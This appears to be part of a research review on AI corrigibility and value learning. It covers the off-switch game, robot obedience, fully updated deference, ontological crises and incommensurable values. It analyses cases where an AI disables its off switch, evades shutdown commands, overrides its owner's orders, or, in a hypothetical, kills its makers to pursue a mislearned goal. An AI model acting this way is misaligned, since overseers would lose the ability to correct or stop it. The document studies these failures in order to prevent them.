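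Now let $p$ be the robot's probability that the act is good, and suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε. Waiting is then worth $10p(1-\varepsilon) - 10(1-p)\varepsilon = 10(p-\varepsilon)$. Acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$, so if $p$ is at least one half,

$$\Delta = 10\,(1-p-\varepsilon).$$

| Robot's probability that the act is good | Human never errs | Errs 1 time in 10 | Errs 3 times in 10 |
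|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be by acting at once. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human, and it bypasses a human who ever makes mistakes. Sometimes we would want the robot to bypass the human. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a large red off switch.

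In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game in which chance determines whether the human is rational and whether the robot is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues object that the game's irrational human, unrealistically, always picks the worse option and that its robot never learns any preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human reports preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from them. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when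 it is uncertain. The table shows the same pattern, and also that uncertainty is not always enough to stop the robot from disabling the switch.

### Should the robot obey?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether this way of handling correction is "a feature" or "a bug". *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that it is a feature, and rejects the premise that the human always chooses correctly. In the paper's model, a human gives the robot an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. If the robot's model of her is right, on average it does at least as well by acting on its best estimate of what she wants as by obeying every order, and it does better if she sometimes gives bad orders. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by acting on its estimate, although it learns more slowly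 from her.

A robot may disobey its owner too often if its model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about. Suppose it assumes that her liking for a cup of coffee is a weighted sum of the cup's size and strength. It can make a small weak cup, a medium one or a large strong one. No weights make the medium cup the single best choice, so if she orders it, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and bring her something else. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots whose models had unnecessary features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

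Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to make robots err towards obedience for now. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence. A robot with an adequate model would nearly always have followed the order. If the robot finds that it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

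Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* argues that a robot's disobedience is a bug. It rejects the premise that the robot's model is correct enough for its beliefs to end up near the truth. In the main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says. If her instructions tell it that θ is 1, it only becomes more confident that the risky action is better. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 costs the human 2.5 on average. The other cases can't make up for this, because she never gains more than 2 in any of them.

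An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot can decide whether to obey it. If the designer forces the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. She gets 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the command works, it will, and her expected result becomes negative again. Carey says that a mistaken prior would cause the same trouble as the sign error. The off-switch game shows why, since a robot whose prior wrongly assigns zero probability to a bad outcome is in the bottom row of the table.

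Carey also points out that a robot could pass the obedience test and then do the wrong thing for ever. This would happen if it couldn't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performed the bad one when it tried to do either, because it would still predict its owner's orders perfectly. He would prefer a small, separately verified module that shuts the robot down even when the rest of its code is faulty, and a robot that has some reason to keep the module. Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose a utility function that gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over any task.

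Carey's demand is hard to dismiss, since people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. The known guarantees for assistance games rely on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in such a game will shut down when it should if, among other conditions, the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knows everything the human has observed. In practice, people may use the switch because they have noticed something the machine has missed.

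### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with no programming errors may not defer for long. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases an objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, on this possibility.

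Give the robot that option in the example with +10 and −10. If it can find out the value of $U$ at a cost of $c$, disabling the switch first is worth $6 - c$. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 6, so the robot still waits. But if she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth only 5, and the robot disables the switch whenever $c$ is less than 1. More generally, let $h_\theta$ be what people would bring about after switching the agent off, if θ is correct. An agent that could bring about the same thing can do at least as well once it knows θ:

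$$\max_a U_\theta(a) \;\ge\; U_\theta(h_\theta).$$

This holds for every θ, so an agent that expects to learn θ easily has no reason to let people switch it off in the meantime.

That would be harmless if the agent were sure to learn what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that has mistakenly come to value paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but doesn't yet know the colour. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that it should let them because a world run by people would at least contain plenty of the right colour. The AI asks them what the colour is, kills them and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about the colour, but not about whether it should value paperclips. According to the post, the incentive to do this remains even if the AI's final utility function differs from ours by only 0.1%.

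The post also records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody knows how to make a modern AI system play an assistance game. Russell replied that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Yudkowsky conceded that programmers can train a system to pursue a clear goal in an artificial environment that they fully understand, but not to pursue one out in the world, beyond what its sensors show. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained neural networks to play an assistance game, which answers Yudkowsky's broad claim. However, their training program could read the plan of every house, so their result does not answer his narrower claim about goals out in the world.

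Russell also rejected the complaint that learning human values only moves the problem up a level because someone still has to write the learning rule. He said that writing an algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule would probably be far simpler than a full description of human values. But he argued that if the rule is wrong, the agent will pursue whatever it has learned, and having learned from people won't make it accept shutdown.

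Finally, Russell maintained that the agent would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He expected it to start with a weak prior over utility functions and converge gradually. He thus rejects the premise that the agent will settle on a wrong utility function while people still need to stop it, whereas Yudkowsky rejects the premise that the agent has to leave its switch alone in order to learn. A weak prior does help, because an agent that still gives some probability to the true utility function can take someone reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits this benefit. If the evidence rule mistakes people's errors for their wishes, the agent can converge on the wrong utility function even from a prior that includes the right one, and by then it will no longer see a reason to defer.

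## When no candidate utility function is right

People's errors can mislead an agent even when its candidates include the right utility function. The agent is worse off if the right function is missing, because Bayesian learning converges on the truth only if the prior gives some probability to the truth or something close to it. That condition can fail because the designer left out the right function, because the agent's picture of the world changes, or because no single right function exists.

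### A function missing from the list

Suppose the household helper doesn't know how much sugar its principal likes in her tea. One candidate utility function adds a point for every spoonful and the other subtracts a point. In fact she likes two spoonfuls best, and her utility for $s$ spoonfuls is $-(s-2)^2$. The helper's evidence rule assumes she picks the better of two cups nine times in ten.

She chooses five times between no sugar and one spoonful, or between one and two, and takes the sweeter cup each time. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of "more is better" by nine, so the odds reach 59,049 to 1. The next day the helper makes the tea by itself and puts in ten spoonfuls, the most the cup will hold, which gives her a utility of −64.

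Until then, the helper had predicted every choice correctly. It would have passed the obedience test that Milli and colleagues proposed, because its model fits everything she did. An agent usually notices sooner when it is missing a hypothesis about the world. If the helper thinks the kettle takes either two minutes or four, and it really takes three, the forecast is a minute out every time. A factual hypothesis can also fit all the past data and fail in a new case, but the agent then sees the failure. Here the helper sees only that she pours her tea away. No prediction about that follows from a utility function alone, and the evidence rule allows for one mistake in ten.

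If the helper counts each rejected cup as a choice of less sugar, five rejections bring the odds back to even. After a sixth, it concludes that less is better and serves tea with no sugar. After two complaints about the unsweetened tea, it goes back to ten spoonfuls. It never concludes that both candidates are wrong, because their probabilities must add up to one.

A utility function is a latent variable, a part of a model that nobody observes directly. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why, when a model is wrong, good predictions don't show that its latent variables are right. Suppose an economist infers shoppers' utilities from the drinks they buy but has no record of the weather. The economist may attribute the shoppers' liking for cold drinks to something else that varied with the temperature, and may also underestimate the difference between the utilities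 of hot and cold drinks, so that the choices seem due to chance. More data of the same kind would not help, just as it would not help someone fitting a straight line to a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the data come from, so a line fitted only to the rising part would not fit the rest.

Steinhardt suggests trusting an inferred utility function only if it predicts well across many different situations, including ones that haven't happened yet. The helper would have failed this test if anyone had asked what the principal would do with ten spoonfuls. But Steinhardt concedes that people can't easily train a system on situations that haven't happened. They also may not think of the situation that matters.

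### Making room for other functions

The obvious remedy is to add more candidate functions, which can help even when they are improbable. Suppose the helper had given a prior probability of 1% to the function that peaks at two spoonfuls, and had split the rest evenly between the other two. Her five choices don't distinguish this function from "more is better", so its probability rises to about 2%. If the candidates are on a common scale, the helper still expects ten spoonfuls to be better than two, with an expected score of 8.5 points for ten and 2 for two. But it now has a reason to ask first, because a truthful answer would remove a 2% risk of losing 64 points, which is worth about 1.3 points.

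Longer lists of candidate utility functions need more computation and evidence, and they include more wrong functions that fit the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a list of every possible function includes the exact opposite of what the person wants, and that this function fits her behaviour as well as the right one does when paired with a suitable account of her errors.

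A designer could instead reserve some probability for "none of these", so that the helper can discover that something is wrong with its list. London and Mohseni mention a similar device for acts, a catch-all proposition for everything the agent has not yet thought of doing. Suppose the helper gives 10% to a catch-all candidate, under which she is equally likely to choose either cup. After her first five choices, that probability falls to about 1%. It then rises to 59% after she rejects three cups of very sweet tea, and to 95% after she rejects six.

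The catch-all hypothesis that no candidate is right gives no scores to outcomes, so the helper can't include it in an average. The designer still has to decide what the helper should do when the catch-all becomes highly probable. Stopping to ask for better candidates is reasonable for a helper making tea, but it may come too late for an agent whose first mistake is irreversible.

### Predicting the utility of something new

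*Nonparametric Predictive Utility Inference* (Houlding and Coolen, 2012) uses no list of candidate utility functions. Its method is for people with very vague prior beliefs, such as someone facing a fruit that nobody has described to her. She has tried $n$ other fruits, whose utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$ she knows on a scale from 0 to 1. If, before trying them, she had no reason to expect any of the $n+1$ fruits to be better than the others, then the new fruit is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its utility therefore has a probability of $1/(n+1)$ of falling in each of the $n+1$ intervals into which the known values divide the scale.

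The method makes no assumption about where in a gap the utility falls, so it gives a range for the expected utility instead of a single number:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i u_i \;\le\; E[U_{\text{new}}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n+1}\Big(1+\sum_i u_i\Big).$$

In Houlding and Coolen's example, the five known fruits have utilities of 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, which sum to 2.25. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into six gaps, so the new fruit's expected utility lies between 2.25/6 = 0.375 and 3.25/6 ≈ 0.542. If the decision maker tries it and finds that its utility is 0.6, the range for a second new fruit is 0.407 to 0.55. The width of the range is one divided by the number of gaps, so it narrows as she tries more new fruits.

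To choose, she needs a rule for comparing ranges. A cautious rule compares the lower ends and assumes that every future discovery will fall at the bottom of its gap, while an optimistic rule uses the upper ends and the tops of the gaps. Suppose the only familiar fruit on sale is worth 0.4. For a single choice, a cautious buyer takes it, because 0.4 is more than 0.375, the lower end of the new fruit's range. If she will choose three times, even a cautious buyer tries something new first, because she expects a total of at least 1.32 from doing so and only 1.2 from the familiar fruit. If the familiar fruit is worth 0.5, only an optimistic buyer experiments over three choices. If it is worth 0.7, neither buyer does. Trying new things can therefore be worthwhile even with almost no prior, although adaptive utility derived its value from a prior over θ.

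The method would also have avoided the mistake in the tea example. Suppose none, one and two spoonfuls are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the principal. If ten spoonfuls are treated as something new, their range is 0.375 to 0.625. Even an optimistic helper making a single cup would therefore serve two, which are worth 0.8. That choice would be right, but the method reaches it rather crudely, by ignoring the trend in the data. It would give the same range for three spoonfuls, although they probably taste much like two.

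Houlding and Coolen list the choice of scale among their open problems, because a new experience may be far better or worse than any before it. The upper and lower ends of the range depend on what 0 and 1 stand for. The method also assumes that a single experience reveals a utility exactly, so it doesn't help an agent that must infer someone else's utilities from behaviour.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

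Even if a designer lists the right utility function among the candidates, it can become useless when the agent changes its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its physics with quantum theory, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. Its utility function no longer applies to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model. If all the agent's candidate functions use the old terms, they all fail, and shifting probability among them doesn't help.

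An agent that maximises a reward signal escapes the crisis, because its observations stay the same whatever it thinks is behind them. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about changes in the world and not about the signal. He proposes to translate the old utility function instead. For each state $s$ of the new model, a mapping φ gives a probability to each state $t$ of the old one, and the new utility is the average

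$$u_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,u_{\text{old}}(t).$$

To find φ, a program also looks for a mapping in the opposite direction and adjusts both so that each model can roughly reproduce the other's predictions. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what moving left would do, and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. The program measures each mismatch by how far one probability distribution is from the other and tries to minimize the total.

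De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table below shows the best mapping the program found from ten random starting points. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing on the second square.

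| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the answer is the one most people would give. For the other goal, the middle square gets half a point because the agent's old goal never settled whether that square counts, not because the agent doubts where it is standing.

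De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large ones. The search can also stop at a mapping that is better than its neighbours but not the best. More fundamentally, the mapping depends only on how states behave, not on why anyone cared about them.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses a legal case to show why an agent needs to know the reasons behind people's values. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, this would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it did owners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible.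 An agent that knew only that people wanted ownership to extend upwards without limit could not have reached that judgement, however well it matched the world before aeroplanes to the world after them.

These problems don't rule out value uncertainty, because an agent could treat rival translations as candidates and learn which is right. For instance, De Blanc allows that the agent in the corridor should perhaps stand one step from the right-hand end, since the corridor is longer than expected. The agent could give that reading some probability and ask whether it is right. It would need a rule for how evidence bears on translations as well as on utilities, and somebody would have to think of the right translation.

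### Utility over propositions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) attributes the problem to a view he calls reductive utility, in which a utility function scores complete physical descriptions of the universe. Anything the agent cares about, such as beauty or warmth, then has to be computed from particles, and the computation loses its inputs if the agent's theory of physics changes.

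Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, where "the room is warm" can have its own desirability, just as a proposition about particles can. No proposition has to describe a world completely. When the agent adopts quantum theory, it keeps its desire for a warm room and only needs to form beliefs about how warmth relates to quantum states. If a warm room is worth 1, a cold one is worth 0 and nothing else matters, then a quantum state that makes warmth 90% likely is worth 0.9. This is the same average as de Blanc's, with the agent's ordinary beliefs in place of φ.

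The proposal also suits value uncertainty, because on Demski's view someone who knew every physical fact could still be unsure about a moral question. On the reductive view, that person could not be unsure about utility.

Using expected utility allows some utility functions that no program can compute. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute the utility of a history in which the agent never presses the button, because it would have to check every day forever. But the agent can calculate its expected utility from the probability that it will ever press the button. If that probability starts at 1/2, including 1/4 for the first day, the expected utility is 0. After a day without pressing, the probability that the agent never will rises to 2/3, and the expected utility falls to about −3.3.

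In a critical review published with Demski's post, the reviewer accepts that the ontology problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change desirabilities, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer adds that the expectations can be impossible to compute. For example, if the button is pressed exactly when a randomly chosen program halts, no algorithm can calculate the probability that it is ever pressed. The reviewer also points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that tackles the ontology problem while keeping utility functions but has its own drawbacks.

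Demski hopes that logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can hold coherent beliefs, can supply the missing rules for updating. He admits that such an agent might forever put off pressing the button while still expecting to press it eventually. Keeping the old propositions also does not settle what they mean in new cases. For example, "Landowners control the air above their land" was a reasonable proposition before aeroplanes, but keeping its desirability fixed would have prevented all flights.

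### Choosing without a single ranking

The discussion so far has assumed that a right utility function exists, even if the agent misses or mistranslates it. In 1990 the philosopher Isaac Levi set out a theory, summarised by London and Mohseni, for agents whose values conflict and who have not settled how to weigh them. The agent may have run out of time to think, or there may be no uniquely correct trade-off. In either case, the agent considers every weighted average of its values and may choose any act that is best under at least one of those averages. If several acts qualify, it applies further values to choose among them.

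Suppose a friend asks for an opinion of her bad novel:

| Act | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Be frank | 8 | 2 |
| Praise it | 2 | 8 |
| Change the subject | 4 | 4 |

Frankness is best if honesty has more than half the weight, and praise is best if honesty has less. Changing the subject is never best, so Levi's rule excludes it, even though neither of the other acts beats it on both values. If the agent also prefers acts it can take back, it can choose praise, since the agent can still be frank later.

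This differs from being unsure which weighting is correct. An agent that averages honesty and kindness with equal weight rates frankness and praise exactly equal, so raising both of praise's scores by 0.1 would make it choose praise. Under Levi's rule, both acts would still be permissible after that increase. London and Mohseni note that such choices need not fit any utility function.

This freedom can leave an agent worse off. If it holds the improved version of praise, it may exchange that for frankness, and then exchange frankness for the original version. Levi's rule permits each exchange on its own, but the original version is worse than the improved one on both values. The agent can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them.

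Levi's rule does not assume one complete ranking, but it is compatible with value uncertainty. An agent could know that both values matter and still be unsure how honest a particular reply would be, or which weightings are reasonable.

### Preferences that people cannot complete

Benavoli and colleagues apply a similar idea to machines that learn from people. They showed that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare may look irrational, and their model makes this precise. She has two utility functions, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and combines them with a weight $w$ that varies a little from one choice to the next, around an average of $t$. For an observer, the probability that she picks $x$ over $y$ is then approximately

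$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the advantages of $x$ under the two functions, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability.

For the novel, frankness scores 6 points higher on honesty and 6 points lower on kindness. If the weight on honesty averages 0.6 and τ is 0.1, the numerator and denominator are both 1.2, so she is frank 84% of the time. A robot that assumes a single utility function will conclude that she slightly prefers frankness and that she makes a mistake about one time in six. If it is also certain of her utilities, it will never defer to her.

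One proposal is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. In a simulated example, a program recovered two hidden functions from 100 such choices. If the person is rational, no alternative then scores higher on every function than deferring does, but deferring isn't necessarily the best option. Where the functions conflict, the robot remains undecided and takes no action.

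Benavoli and colleagues also use more than one score in their proposal to give shutdown commands absolute priority. They score each option for obedience and for the task, and the task score decides only between options that are equal in obedience. Adding a bonus for obedience to a single score would not work. If the bonus is 100 and each completed task is worth 10, a robot that can complete eleven more tasks by ignoring the command will ignore it. If the bonus is infinite, differences between tasks no longer affect the total, so the robot cannot choose among them. Benavoli and colleagues warn that giving "do not kill" the same absolute priority might forbid the robot to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk.

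Their argument rules out a single complete utility function but makes uncertainty more important. The robot still has a probability distribution over each of the functions it is learning, and they consider uncertainty necessary for safety.

### Whether there is anything to estimate

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026; first released December 2025) goes further, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the true utility function that the agent in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Such an agent always assumes that its principal has a utility function, even when it is unsure which one.

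That is a fair description of the framework, and it also fits the helper with two theories about sugar. But agents could be uncertain in other ways, for instance about which values count or which trade-offs are acceptable. Spizzirri replies that keeping several objectives only delays the problem, because whenever the agent acts, it must use some weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Followers of Levi could accept arbitrary choice, because if no weighting is correct, an agent that picks one of the permissible acts hasn't missed a better one.

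One of Spizzirri's two further arguments starts from Hume's point that facts alone never establish what ought to be done, so no record of people's choices can show what an agent should value. This objection is strong against an agent that seeks the correct morality, but weaker against one meant to find out what its principal wants. Spizzirri answers that assuming the principal's wants take the form of a utility function is already a value judgement.

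The other argument is that an advanced system changes the world in which people defined its values. For example, consent might mean explicit approval when designers train an assistant. Later, users may approve things only because the assistant has won their trust, so their explicit approval no longer shows that they decided freely. This is the landowners' problem again, except that the agent caused the change.

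Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes a trap when the process it governs can no longer revise it. Spizzirri counts continual updating towards a fixed target as closed too, which includes a value learner whose candidate utility functions and evidence rule stay fixed. The alternative would be an agent whose concepts of value develop through its dealings with people. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one, and doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail. Such an agent would also bring back the danger of rigging, because Armstrong and colleagues expect a learning process to be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs.

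### A distribution as an approximation

Someone who favours averaging can accept much of this and reply that a probability distribution over utility functions may be useful even if none of them is true. An act that maximises a weighted average of the agent's values is best under at least one weighting, so Levi's rule permits it. If every value has some weight, the agent also never picks an act that is worse on all of them. If the weights stay fixed, it avoids the pair of exchanges that left Levi's agent worse off. Averaging only settles choices that the values themselves leave open. An observer also couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour whether 0.6 is a probability or a weight.

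The reply is weaker for an agent that learns. If there is a true function, more evidence should make the agent more certain of it. But suppose the friend's adviser is frank 84% of the time because the values conflict. A learner that assumes one function will grow confident that the other 16% of choices are errors, and it may start to correct them. A model in which the weights keep varying would predict the same choices without treating any as mistakes.

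An approximation can also be good in one range and terrible in another. "More sugar is better" described the principal's taste very well between no sugar and two spoonfuls. The helper made a mistake because it looked for the cup with the highest score, which was very different from any she had been offered. A more capable agent can find more such options, so the same approximation can become more dangerous as the agent improves.
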